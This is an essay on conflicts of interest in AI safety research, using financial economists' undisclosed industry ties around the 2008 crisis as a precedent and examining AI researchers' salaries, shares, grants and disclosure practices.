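# Conflicts of interest in AI safety research: lessons from financial economics

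## What a conflict of interest is and why it matters for expert advice

AI safety research is the work of finding, measuring and reducing harm from AI systems. Many of the people who do it work for a company that builds these systems, own shares in one, or depend on one for grants, data or access to models. Governments and the public rely on their advice and can seldom check it. Financial economists were in a similar position before the 2008 crisis. Some who advised on financial regulation also worked for financial firms, and their readers often did not know it. AI safety researchers can learn from that precedent.

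*Experts* (Goldman 2001) asked how a layperson could reasonably trust one expert over another without becoming an expert too. Goldman, a philosopher, considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, past record, and interests or biases. Arguments help little when the layperson cannot assess their premises, and agreement helps little when the experts all take their views from the same few people. Goldman thought past record might be the best guide, because a layperson who cannot predict an eclipse can still look up on the day and see whether the astronomer was right. Predictions about AI systems that nobody has built yet cannot be checked this way until late, perhaps too late. Laypeople then have to rely more on what they know of an expert's interests, which Goldman counted among the more accessible facts about an expert. But interests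 are hard to use as evidence when a whole field shares one bias, because a second opinion is then biased in the same way as the first.

### A situation, not an offence

A widely used definition comes from a 2009 report by a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, part of the National Academies. According to its chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, people have a conflict of interest when their situation creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence their professional judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve, which for a researcher means valid findings. Secondary interests include money, advancement, recognition and favours to friends, and most are legitimate. The conflict exists whether or not the secondary interest actually influences the person's judgement.

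*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for protecting AI systems, contains a clear example of a conflict of interest. Its recommendations include auditing protocols for AI companies and specifications for top-level "red-teaming", in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Under the conflict-of-interest policy of the research institute RAND, the paper discloses that these recommendations match services that the company Irregular sells and could enlarge its market. Irregular's researchers also co-designed the study's method. This is a conflict of interest even though the recommendations may well be right and nobody has done anything improper.

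People with a conflict of interest often ask others to judge their work and ignore their finances. The National Academies committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish a person's motive, and that seriously trying to would be slow and intrusive. Most readers cannot judge the work either, and those who can may do so only after the harm is done. Many research decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on each side.

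A conflict of interest differs from fraud, which requires an intention to deceive. It also differs from honest error, which has no consistent direction and so tends to cancel out across many studies. A shared financial stake pushes all the mistakes in the same direction.

Ideology is harder to separate from a conflict of interest, and scholars disagree about whether it counts as one. In a 2005 Scottish case, a judge found Imperial Tobacco's paid expert witnesses less biased than the unpaid experts on the other side, who had given their careers to the subject. Bero and Grundy (2016), in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, reject this reasoning and propose three tests for a conflict of interest. First, a person could in principle get rid of it, for example by selling shares, but cannot get rid of their training or world view. Second, it biases judgement in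 a predictable direction. Third, its influence can spread well beyond one individual, as when a sponsor funds a whole line of research. They also cite an analysis of experts whom the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees had excluded for "intellectual" conflicts. Every exclusion led to a decision that favoured industry, and no committee had excluded anyone for supporting a drug.

In *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* (2018), the legal scholar Marc Rodwin favors an even narrower definition. He argues that in law, a conflict of interest requires both an obligation to serve someone or perform a role and incentives or divided loyalties that encourage a breach of that obligation. The concept stops being useful if it includes every source of bias, and Rodwin observes that most people who want to broaden it also want more tolerance for financial conflicts.

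On either view, a researcher's belief that AI could escape human control is not a conflict of interest, and neither is the belief that such fears are overblown. A grant from a donor who shares the researcher's belief may be one, because the researcher could decline the grant and it rewards reaching a particular conclusion.

The most obvious stake is money, including salaries, shares, consulting fees and research grants. The National Academies committee explained that policies concentrate on money because it is easier to measure and regulate than other interests, not because it corrupts more. Career prospects are less clear-cut. Bero and Grundy class ambition as an ordinary interest, since a scientist can win fame on either side of a question. That reasoning is weaker where one industry offers many of the best jobs, because ambition then favours one side. Access to data or models works much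 like money for a researcher who cannot publish without it. Reputation and politics also bias judgement, but they usually fail the tests above and are better handled by including a mix of viewpoints on a panel than by requiring a declaration. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) includes a broad disclosure checklist for AI research. It covers funding, free computing power or model access, current and former jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with a stake in language models, whether or not the researcher thinks any of these mattered.

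### How a stake bends judgement

Motivated reasoning means weighing evidence more favourably when it supports a conclusion one wants to be true. Ziva Kunda's *The case for motivated reasoning* (1990), the classic statement of the idea, argues that people move towards the conclusions they want only as far as they can construct a justification that looks reasonable. Motivated reasoning should therefore be easiest where evidence is thin or ambiguous, as much of the evidence about future AI systems is.

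Having a stake in a dispute can bias a person's judgment of it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes experiments in which volunteers played plaintiff or defendant, read the same case file, and guessed what a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as defendants'. In a further experiment with business students and a $100,000 claim, the two sides' guesses differed by about $21,800, even though accurate guesses earned a reward. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect, and they expected their opponents to show it but thought themselves immune. Asking the business students to write down the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap to under $5,000.

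Conflicts of interest can bias professionals too. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) gave 139 auditors five invented cases that accounting rules did not settle. Auditors told that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told that they worked for an outside investor. The gap is modest, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was in the same direction but not statistically significant. However, the experiment involved no real client or fee. In follow-up experiments, other volunteers were paid to make accurate private estimates, but these shared the bias of their public ones, which suggests that they believed their own skewed judgements.

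Capture is the drift of experts or regulators towards the interests of the industry they study or oversee, often without bribery. Under Daniel Carpenter and David Moss's stricter definition for regulators, quoted in The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation must turn away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly", and the industry must intend this and bring it about. Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree, unlike an older view in which firms simply buy their regulators. Carpenter concedes in ProMarket, the Stigler Center's publication, that "the public interest" is hard to define.

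Four companies control 85% of US beef processing, and in 2021 the Department of Agriculture commissioned academic economists to study the effects. Their 200-page report largely played down the companies' market power. Kate Conlow recounts that several contributors had ties to the industry. That looks like capture, although the ties alone do not prove that the conclusion was wrong or that the industry was responsible for it.

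### The 2008 crisis and AI safety research

In the decades before 2008, the United States loosened its financial rules. In 1999 Congress repealed the Depression-era provisions that kept ordinary banks and securities firms apart, and in 2000 it exempted most privately traded derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) from oversight. Meanwhile, banks bundled home loans, many of them to borrowers with poor credit, into securities, then bundled slices of those securities into new ones. Few buyers could assess the risk. When house prices fell and borrowers stopped paying, the losses spread through the financial system. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt in September 2008, governments rescued other institutions, and a deep recession followed. Lawmakers then argued over how much capital banks should hold, how to police derivatives and whether to break up the largest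 banks. Congress passed its main response, the Dodd–Frank Act, in 2010. Economists advised and testified throughout. Conlow writes that several prominent academics who helped shape policy before or after the crash were also working for firms and industry associations that benefited.

AI safety research covers harms ranging from present misuse, such as fraud or help with cyberattacks, to the loss of human control over very capable systems. Some researchers test models for dangerous abilities. Others work on alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. Still others study models' internal workings or design rules for companies and states. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of this work, but much of it happens inside AI companies, the firms that develop advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. There are good reasons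 for this, since large technology companies have the data, computing power and skilled staff that modern AI research needs, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) notes. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), specialists in AI safety and ethics doubted the rigour and neutrality of industry research, while the study stressed the value of companies' data and talent. One participant added that the distrust is mutual, because safety researchers tend to think much of the good work has come from outside traditional academia.

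### From a tie to a skewed body of evidence

A conflict of interest causes harm in steps. A researcher acquires a stake, and readers do not learn of it. The stake may then bias findings, influence the choice of topics, determine who gets data or models and on what terms, and affect how alarming or reassuring the experts sound in public. Remedies can address any of these steps, and they range from disclosure to funding that no company controls. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, stress that few of the techniques industries use to influence science involve fraud.

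*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Academic Economists in Law and Policymaking*, by Conlow, describes how the ride-hailing company Uber paid academic economists hundreds of thousands of dollars for research while governments were deciding whether to regulate it like a taxi firm. Early versions of one paper disclosed no ties to Uber. The later version referred readers to a web page, where a drop-down menu showed that one co-author was an Uber employee and shareholder. Critics said another paper overstated drivers' earnings by not subtracting the cost of running a car. Talking points from the research then appeared in congressional hearings and at a Federal Trade Commission workshop. A body of research can be lopsided even if individual papers in it are sound. The economist Luigi Zingales warned that Uber's control of its data could bias research, but he judged one of the papers very well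 executed and its results credible.

### Limits of the comparison

Most of the economists held university posts and consulted for finance part-time. Conlow cites a study in which nearly 80% of academic financial economists had worked in some capacity with private institutions. A reader who saw only a professor's university had no reason to suspect such ties. Many AI safety researchers, by contrast, are full-time company staff, and their papers usually carry the company's name, so disclosing their employer adds little to what readers already know. Disclosure matters more for less visible ties, such as shares kept after leaving a company, a grant to a university laboratory, or free use of a model. Full-time staff may also have more at stake, since a consultant who loses a client still has a professorship.

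AI companies also control the systems that researchers need to study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that technology companies generate and control the data that regulators would need to regulate them, and that their scientists generally sign non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. They compare this to a world in which only oil and gas companies had data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Most of their evidence concerns social media, but the argument is also fairly strong for AI. Before 2008, economists outside the banks could not see every private contract either, but they had market prices, company accounts and mortgage records, and bank examiners could demand to see the books. Outsiders can freely test an AI model if the company has published its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The most capable models are mostly closed, and even published weights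 reveal little about the training data or about what happens when millions of people use the system.

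## Financial economists' undisclosed ties before and after the 2008 crisis

Undisclosed ties are easier to document than biased findings, because anyone can compare experts' public disclosures with their CVs. *Dangerous interconnectedness* (Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein, 2012) made this comparison for 19 prominent academic economists, covering the years 2005 to 2009. Most of them worked for financial firms, and few mentioned it in their articles or interviews. The figure of nearly 80% that Conlow cites for academic financial economists almost certainly comes from this study, so it describes only these 19 people.

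### The sample and the search for ties

The 19 belonged to two groups that had published proposals for reforming finance. Fifteen were the economists of the Squam Lake group, which first met in November 2008, at the height of the crisis. They included former advisers to Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush, according to Harvard Magazine's *Economists Publish Report on Financial Regulation Reform* (2010). The other four belonged to the Financial Reform Task Force, which had support from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large American charity.

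Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein chose these groups because their members had high academic standing, were likely to appear in the media and had taken a position on regulation. They acknowledge that the sample is not random and make no claim about financial economists in general. Financial firms seek out famous professors, so ties were probably more common among these economists than in the wider field. But these were the economists journalists and lawmakers were most likely to consult.

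The two authors searched CVs, web pages, company press releases and news archives for posts at banks, hedge funds, mutual funds, stock exchanges, credit-rating agencies and financial consultancies. They found at least one post for 15 of the 19 economists, eight of whom worked for two or more firms. Three had co-founded a financial firm, nine sat on boards and six worked as consultants.

The figure for consultants is probably too low. Firms publicise their founders and directors, but a consultancy becomes known only if the consultant or the client mentions it. In an earlier version of the study, *Financial Economists, Financial Interests and Dark Corners of the Meltdown*, Epstein and Carrick-Hagenbarth (2010) found ties for 13 economists, only two of them consultants or affiliated experts, and no ties for six others. By 2012 they had found consultancies for two of those six. A third listed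 advisory work for banks but gave no dates, so they left it out of their count. They were never able to trace fees for lectures, commissioned papers or expert testimony in court. A similar search among AI researchers would probably miss the same kinds of income, and it would also miss shares, which few people list on a CV.

### Who disclosed, and where

Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein then read what the economists had published between January 2005 and October 2009. Of the 15 with financial ties, 13 never disclosed them in any of the academic papers reviewed. Eleven of the 15 had also written for the general media, given interviews or testified, and eight of those 11 never mentioned a tie when they did so. Across academic and public work combined, 11 of the 15 disclosed no ties.

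Adding up the study's counts for each person gives 3 disclosures in about 140 academic papers and 21 in about 140 media items. One man accounts for 16 of the 21. He had co-founded a firm and often wrote academic articles supporting a product it sold, so it was hard to avoid mentioning the firm.

The study treated every publication as one that called for disclosure, whether or not it had anything to do with the economist's firm. A technical paper by a bank director therefore counts against its author as much as an opinion piece on bank regulation, which makes the academic figure look worse than it is. The media figure is more telling, because economists used the media to try to influence policy and readers there knew least about them. The study does not name the economists, on the grounds that the problem lay in the profession's habits and not in individuals. Details were offered on written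 request, but an ordinary reader cannot check the coding.

The 2010 version does name one economist, Darrell Duffie of Stanford. In April 2009 he took audience questions at a panel on the financial crisis, six months after joining the board of Moody's, one of the agencies that had given risky mortgage securities their top rating. He answered two questions, the second about rating agencies, and mentioned his board seat only when a third questioner asked whether the agencies had a conflict of interest, since the companies they rate also pay them. Duffie thought the agencies had simply made a mistake by using models that relied too heavily on past data. That is a respectable view, and Epstein and Carrick-Hagenbarth concede that cause and effect are hard to separate here. But for most of the session the audience thought he had no stake in the matter.

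Few rules required financial economists to disclose their outside ties. The American Economic Association, the main professional body, had no code of ethics and adopted disclosure rules only after the controversy over these ties. University policies mostly dealt with conflicts between a professor's outside work and the university's own interests. An exception was Columbia, which by 2009 required researchers to disclose related financial interests in publications and talks.

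Publicity changed some habits quickly. When Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein looked again at January to April 2011, ten of the 19 economists had posted disclosure statements on their web pages. Disclosure in their articles had changed less. The average rate in academic papers was 28%, but only 3% without a single joint paper by the Squam Lake group. The rate in the media was 44%, averaged over only four people. The joint paper is still a good model for disclosure. It listed the kinds of firm that members worked with, referred readers to their web pages for details, and explained that Kenneth French had stayed out of the deliberations on money market funds because he was involved with a firm that sponsored one.

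### Testimony to Congress

A witness before Congress advises lawmakers on a specific subject, so it is harder to argue there than in an academic journal that a financial tie is irrelevant. For a December 2010 Reuters special report, *For some professors, disclosure is academic*, Flitter, Cooke and da Costa reviewed 96 testimonies that 82 academics gave to the Senate and House committees that handle banking and finance. The testimonies dated from late 2008 to early 2010, while Congress debated financial reform. The reporters compared the text of each testimony with the witness's online CV and found that roughly a third did not reveal their financial affiliations.

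The reporters do not say how many witnesses had an affiliation to disclose. Among those who did, at least a third therefore did not disclose it, and the share may have been much higher. They also relied on CVs, so they will have missed consultancies, as the academic study did.

The witnesses who did not disclose their corporate ties broke no rule, because the Senate committee did not ask academics about such ties and the House committee asked only about federal grants on the subject of the hearing. Hal Scott, a Harvard law professor, testified on financial reform without mentioning his seat on the board of Lazard, a Wall Street firm that had paid him about $260,000 in 2009. He told Reuters that his membership was a matter of public record. Epstein disputes this defence in the same report, saying that nobody who hears a professor on the radio is going to look up the professor's résumé.

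Others told Reuters that their ties were not relevant. That answer was reasonable from Susan Wachter of the University of Pennsylvania, who had testified on the US mortgage market, because her consulting concerned Canadian subprime housing and New York rents, and she said she turned down work on topics she testified about. The answer was much less convincing from René Stulz of Ohio State University. In October 2009 he warned a House hearing on derivatives against rules that might slow the industry's progress in managing risk. He did not mention that he was a director of two Swiss financial firms and two banking groups. Of the 11 witnesses that day, he was the only one presented as an independent expert. Whoever is right in each case, someone other than the person with the tie should also judge whether it is relevant.

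Some witnesses did disclose their ties. John Geanakoplos of Yale, testifying on housing, told the House committee that he was a partner in a hedge fund that traded mortgage-backed securities. Anil Kashyap of the University of Chicago disclosed in a footnote that he consulted for an association owned by 20 banks. Each disclosure was a line or so at most.

The Reuters reporters also noticed a tie through a research centre's funding, which a search for directorships would miss. Economists linked to the Mercatus Center at George Mason University testified about a dozen times, roughly as often as academics from Harvard's business and law schools. The libertarian billionaire Charles Koch helps to fund and run the centre, so an economist there may depend on a donor with strong views on regulation even without having a private client.

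### Did the ties change their views?

Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein built a Financial Reform Index to measure how strictly the 19 economists wanted to regulate finance. Each economist's score is the share of 25 proposals that he or she had publicly supported. The proposals range from mild ones, such as appointing a regulator to watch for risks to the whole financial system, to severe ones, such as breaking up large firms or banning dangerous financial products. Several proposals have a milder and a stricter version, and supporting the stricter one earns credit for both. Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein note that stricter regulation is not necessarily better.

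The economists scored between 0 and 36% on their own statements alone, and between 8 and 36% with their groups' proposals included. The Squam Lake group's joint position scored 28%, or seven of the 25 proposals, and the task force's scored 32%. SAFER, a committee of economists who wanted much stricter regulation, scored 92%.

It is tempting to conclude that money from finance had softened the 19. The scores in the 2012 article do not bear this out. They give the following averages for the economists with ties and for those without:

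| Economists | Number | Average, own statements only | Average, with group proposals | Range, with group proposals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With private financial ties | 15 | 11% | 29% | 8–36% |
| No ties found | 3 | 11% | 31% | 28–32% |

The remaining economist, whose advisory work is undated, scored 28%. The small gap in the fourth column comes from one economist with ties who scored 8% and had signed no group proposal. Without that person, the average for economists with ties is 30%. The two highest scores, both 36%, belonged to economists with several financial posts each. Epstein and Carrick-Hagenbarth made the same comparison in 2010, counting 13 economists with ties and six without. They found averages of 29% and 30%, respectively, and called the two groups' views "virtually identical".

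These numbers also don't show that the ties had no effect. Three people are too few for a comparison. Most of the 19 had signed a group position, which accounts for most of their score and brings the scores closer together. The scores for individual statements partly measure how much a person wrote about reform. Two of the economists who scored zero had no general media articles, and an outspoken opponent of all regulation would also have scored zero.

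The economists without private ties had other interests. In the 2010 version, all but one of the 19 had either a tie to a financial firm or a recent post at a central bank, a government or an international institution, and many of these public bodies had also favoured deregulation. An economist who only hopes for a consultancy also has a reason to please the banks, which a search of CVs would not reveal.

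The comparison with SAFER also has problems. Epstein helped to coordinate SAFER, as he discloses in the article. He and Carrick-Hagenbarth used SAFER's proposals when they drew up the index, so SAFER was bound to score well on it. Their source for SAFER's positions is an article that Epstein co-wrote. Above all, SAFER's members came from a school of economics sceptical of free financial markets, while the 19 had trained and worked in the mainstream. The gap of more than 50 points between the two groups is therefore weak evidence of how money affected either of them. Comparing AI company staff with outside critics would raise the same difficulty, because the two groups often differ in training and outlook as well as in who pays them.

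Epstein was open about his views and funding. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Financial Crisis*, he urged economists to join SAFER or similar groups to counter "self-serving economists" who opposed reform. In a 2011 interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, he listed his own funding, including a grant from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, which the financier George Soros funds. Epstein's opinions are not a conflict of interest by Bero and Grundy's tests, but they are still a good reason to want someone else to do the scoring.

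The study shows that prominent economists with financial ties seldom disclosed them. It does not show that the ties changed their views, and Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein write that their sample is far too small to settle this. They point to medicine, where there is much more evidence that company ties alter findings. Uetricht went further in *The Secret Life of Economists*, presenting the 2010 version as suggesting that economists missed the crash because many of them profited from the policies that caused it. The study lists bad incentives as one possible reason, along with overly abstract models and ideology, but treats choosing between them as outside its scope.

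### The cases in *Inside Job*

Most people who have heard of this problem know it from *Inside Job*, Charles Ferguson's Academy Award-winning 2010 documentary. In *Larry Summers's Subversion of Economics* (2010), an essay reprinted by RealClearMarkets, Ferguson wrote that conflicts of interest had turned economics into "almost a support group" for finance and other industries. He also wrote that the discipline had helped cause the crisis, a claim the academic study does not make.

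Ferguson's film, the Reuters report and the academic study are in part about the same small circle of people, so they are not three independent findings. John Campbell, the chairman of Harvard's economics department, who told Ferguson on camera that such ties were "basically irrelevant", belonged to the Squam Lake group. So did Duffie, Stulz and Frederic Mishkin, who was also a subject of the film.

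Ferguson criticizes Larry Summers most. As a senior Treasury official and then Treasury secretary under President Clinton, Summers backed the 1999 and 2000 laws that loosened the rules on banks and derivatives. By Ferguson's count, he earned more than $20 million from the financial industry between 2001 and his return to government in 2009. In 2005 Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned a conference of central bankers that pay practices in finance could cause a crisis. According to Ferguson, Summers responded by calling Rajan a Luddite.

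Summers pointed out to Carrick-Hagenbarth and Epstein that he had declared his private financial ties. They printed the correction in a footnote, adding that government rules had presumably required the disclosure. The 2010 version of their paper also notes that he often named his private affiliation in his media articles, unlike most of the 19 economists in the study. Epstein told Princeton Alumni Weekly that Summers agreed economists should disclose more. But Summers would not sign Epstein's petition for a code of conduct, because he did not think the American Economic Association was the right body to enforce one.

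The order of events also makes the case against Summers harder to prove. He argued for deregulation early in his career and put it into law before he earned the money Ferguson describes. He joined the hedge fund D. E. Shaw in 2006, after the exchange with Rajan. The hope of a lucrative job later can influence an official, but a sincere belief in markets could produce much the same record. The National Association of Scholars' *The Next Michael Moore*, though written by someone who was "no fan" of Summers, calls it a hatchet job to suggest that self-interest drove his decisions in government. Ferguson was also careless with figures. He said in one interview that Summers made $10 million a year from consulting, which is hard to reconcile with the total in Ferguson's own essay.

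Glenn Hubbard, the dean of Columbia Business School, had been chief economic adviser to President George W. Bush. In 2004 he and the chief economist of Goldman Sachs wrote a paper that praised credit derivatives, contracts that pass on the risk of a borrower's default, for making the financial system more stable. The documentary *Inside Job* reports that the insurer MetLife paid him $250,000 a year as a director, that he had sat on the board of the mortgage lender Capmark, and that he received $100,000 to testify for two Bear Stearns fund managers accused of fraud. The payment for testimony is the least troubling, since a court knows which side has hired an expert witness.

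Sony Pictures' *Inside Job transcript* (2010) shows that Hubbard was inconsistent about disclosure. He told Ferguson that researchers should always disclose a financial conflict, and that failing to do so in a paper would bring serious professional sanctions. Later in the interview he said he did not think his consulting clients were on his CV, and refused to name them. This is strong evidence that his ties were hard to see, but weaker evidence about the 2004 paper, because Ferguson's essay does not give the dates Hubbard joined either board, and many economists without such posts admired derivatives at the time. Hubbard's remarks, like Summers's, contradict Ferguson's claim that these professors "uniformly oppose" disclosure.

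Mishkin's case is the clearest because a particular client received, and may have paid for, a particular conclusion. In 2006 foreign journalists and analysts were starting to doubt Iceland's banks, which had grown very fast. The Iceland Chamber of Commerce paid Mishkin, a Columbia professor, $124,000 to write a report with the Icelandic economist Tryggvi Thor Herbertsson. *Financial Stability in Iceland* found the country's financial regulation and supervision "generally quite strong". Two years later the banking system collapsed. Mishkin's CV later listed the report as *Financial Instability in Iceland*, and when Ferguson asked about this, Mishkin suggested it was a typo.

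The report did not mention the fee. Nelson (2012), in *If those who pay the pipers call the tune*, adds that Mishkin did declare it on the form he had to file when he joined the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. That informed the government but not the report's readers. The film makes the same complaint about Richard Portes of London Business School, who wrote a favourable report for the Chamber a year later. The opening pages of that report, *The Internationalisation of Iceland's Financial Sector* (Portes and Baldursson, 2007), carry the Chamber's name and address and credit one of its staff as a collaborator. A careful reader could have guessed who was behind the report, though not what the authors had earned from it.

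Ferguson argued that the money must have mattered, since neither Mishkin nor Portes had shown any interest in Iceland before the Chamber paid them, and both got it badly wrong. But their mistakes don't prove they were biased. Mishkin told him that he had relied on the information he had, that Iceland's institutions were generally thought to be very good, and that he had trusted its central bank. This is a poor defence of a $124,000 study, particularly as other economists had reached the opposite view. *The Icelandic Banking Collapse* (2023) records that Robert Wade and others raised concerns before the crash in articles, in the *Financial Times* and in lectures in Iceland. Still, a sponsor can get a favourable report without changing anyone's mind. The Chamber could simply have picked economists who already thought well of liberalised finance, in which case the fee would have affected only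 Mishkin's choice of subject.

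## Who pays the people who study AI risk, and what they disclose

The 19 economists' ties were mostly directorships and consultancies, and a determined reader could find many of them in a CV or a press release. Some people who study AI risk have similar ties. Others own shares in a private company whose value can multiply within a few years, or live on grants from donors who own such shares. A paper's title page shows some of these ties, but others leave no public record.

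### Salaries, shares and future jobs

Salary is the easiest financial tie to see. It gives researchers at AI companies a reason not to anger their employer, but their pay seldom depends on a single result. Shares give them a more direct stake. If a safety test delays a product, employees' shares in the company may lose value, including those held by the researcher who ran the test.

Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reports in *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* that investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026. Less than two weeks later, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of their shares. Readers will find it harder to identify shareholders among former employees, because someone who leaves for a charity, a university or a government institute may keep the shares, and readers can't tell this from the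 new affiliation.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and left in November 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model, Claude. When he explained the move in public, a reader asked why he would accept shares in the company, arguing that someone who evaluates a model should not stand to lose a fortune by finding it unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. He wrote that employees who own shares and influence safety decisions lose money by choosing safety, and could lose a great deal in a decision such as dropping out of the race to build advanced AI. Refusing the shares would go far towards solving the problem, though a salary can bias people too.

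He said he planned to take the shares anyway, partly to fund donations and partly for his own security, freedom and family, though he might give them up later. He would try to arrange his finances so that he could afford to leave or to see the shares fall. Few researchers in any field have published such a frank account, but his remedy relies on his own judgement, which the shares could bias.

Another Anthropic employee in the discussion thought the shares had almost no effect. This employee had argued inside the company for costly safety measures and could not recall thinking about the share price at the time. To the employee, friends at work, a secure and prestigious job and the wish not to hurt people's feelings seemed much stronger influences. A reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. Volunteers in the experiments with plaintiffs and defendants also thought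 they were immune to bias.

One good argument for holding shares is that a researcher who urges colleagues to delay a product may be more persuasive if the delay would cost the researcher money as well. This works inside a company, where everyone knows which decisions are expensive, but outsiders often don't know. Many people believe, for example, that AI companies warn of extinction because the warnings are good for business.

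The hope of a future job is harder to detect than pay or shares. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites research in which 25% of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. A student who expects to make that move has a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies years before one hires them. The same goes for people at AI safety charities. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with each dollar or hour. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees, including three recruiters, had registered for one of the movement's conferences in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from four rival AI companies combined.

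### Grants, consulting and computing power

Researchers have little at stake in a grant they have already received, because the money rarely depends on the result, but they have more at stake in the next one. A fellowship can be a young researcher's entire income, and when it ends the researcher usually has to apply again to the same few funders.

A researcher who credits a government programme for funding may also be receiving company money, because the name on a grant does not always show where the money came from. The UK government's AI Security Institute, for example, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the fund had collected £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners and was supporting 60 projects.

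A researcher who consults for an AI company has a fee and the next contract at stake. Consulting is as hard to trace in AI as it was in finance, and nobody has published a count of the AI safety researchers who do it. Computer science professors also start companies, which ties them more closely to the industry than consulting does, because a founder's shares may be worth far more than any fee.

Some researchers can't work without free computing power and access to models, though neither looks like income. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, argue that universities' need for computing power and data makes them dependent on companies and therefore vulnerable. Organisations that test companies' unreleased models depend even more on access.

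### What the counts of papers measure

Bosten and Kleinberg also provide one of the largest counts of company ties in a branch of AI. From an archive of the main conferences and journals in language processing, the field that produced chatbots, they downloaded almost 67,000 papers dated 2000 to 2024. They discarded entries with missing or garbled data, which left 58,687 papers. They then sorted the authors' affiliations by searching for company names and abbreviations such as "Ltd" or "GmbH".

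In the study, 27.65% of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation. The share stayed below a quarter from 2002 to 2018, reached 36% in 2022 and was still above a third in 2024. It was highest at the two most prominent conferences (35% and 32%) and was 18% at workshops. The study's conclusion that one in three papers has a conflict of interest is therefore true of recent years but not of the whole period.

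The count also depends on a broad definition, since Bosten and Kleinberg treat every company affiliation as a conflict. An engineer at Uber who improves a method for parsing sentences may have no stake in how the experiment turns out. But the count is too low in another respect, because it misses professors who own shares in a company but list only their university on the paper. The ties it does include are printed on the papers. Company staff alone wrote only 1,574 of the 16,226 papers with a company tie. Company and university researchers wrote the other 90% together, and their affiliations do not show who paid for the work or who had the final say over it.

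The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main conferences in its field, did not require authors to provide a conflict-of-interest statement, although the same researchers have to provide one when they publish in academic journals.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* measured funding by collecting the funders named in the acknowledgements of about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. From 2018 to 2022, 10% of the papers named a company as a funder, 51% named a public or non-profit funder, and the rest named no funder. The company share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These company figures include every funder that was neither public nor non-profit, not only large technology firms. The true company share is probably higher, since some authors do not mention their funders. The data also leave out NeurIPS, one of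 the largest AI conferences, and end before the boom that followed ChatGPT.

The two studies counted different things, so their figures of a tenth and a third do not necessarily conflict. The first study includes company employees, but the second mostly leaves them out because employees do not thank their employer for a grant. Neither study could detect shares or consulting fees, and neither deals with AI safety research in particular. The closest figure is from an earlier analysis that *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* cites, in which 59% of papers on the ethical and social implications of AI in leading journals had at least one author with financial ties to Big Tech.

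Researchers worried about these ties before the present boom. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) compared technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. They listed 14 companies, including Google, Facebook and OpenAI, and found at least two of them among the top-tier sponsors of NeurIPS every year from 2015. They also found that all but one of the conference's workshops on ethics and fairness between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked, or had recently worked, for one of these companies. The exception, a workshop on AI in financial services, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

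Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the technology companies set out to influence anyone. The tobacco companies' intentions became known only because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents, and no comparable record exists for AI. Abdalla and Abdalla found that a large majority of the computer science professors they examined had at some point received money from the technology companies or worked for them, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reproduces their chart of this result. The chart counts a single award from many years ago the same as a current grant.

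### Where the charitable money comes from

Charities do much of the research on AI safety, and a few donors pay for a large part of it. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, started the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 to give away his fortune. Open Philanthropy began by distributing this money. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and now also advises other wealthy donors, though Moskovitz is still its biggest funder. According to Transformer, Open Philanthropy funded AI safety work before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

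This money did not originally come from the companies that most AI safety researchers study, although Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since become an AI company. The bigger problem is that researchers have few other funders. In October 2025 the organisation acknowledged that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and urged new donors to correct its blind spots.

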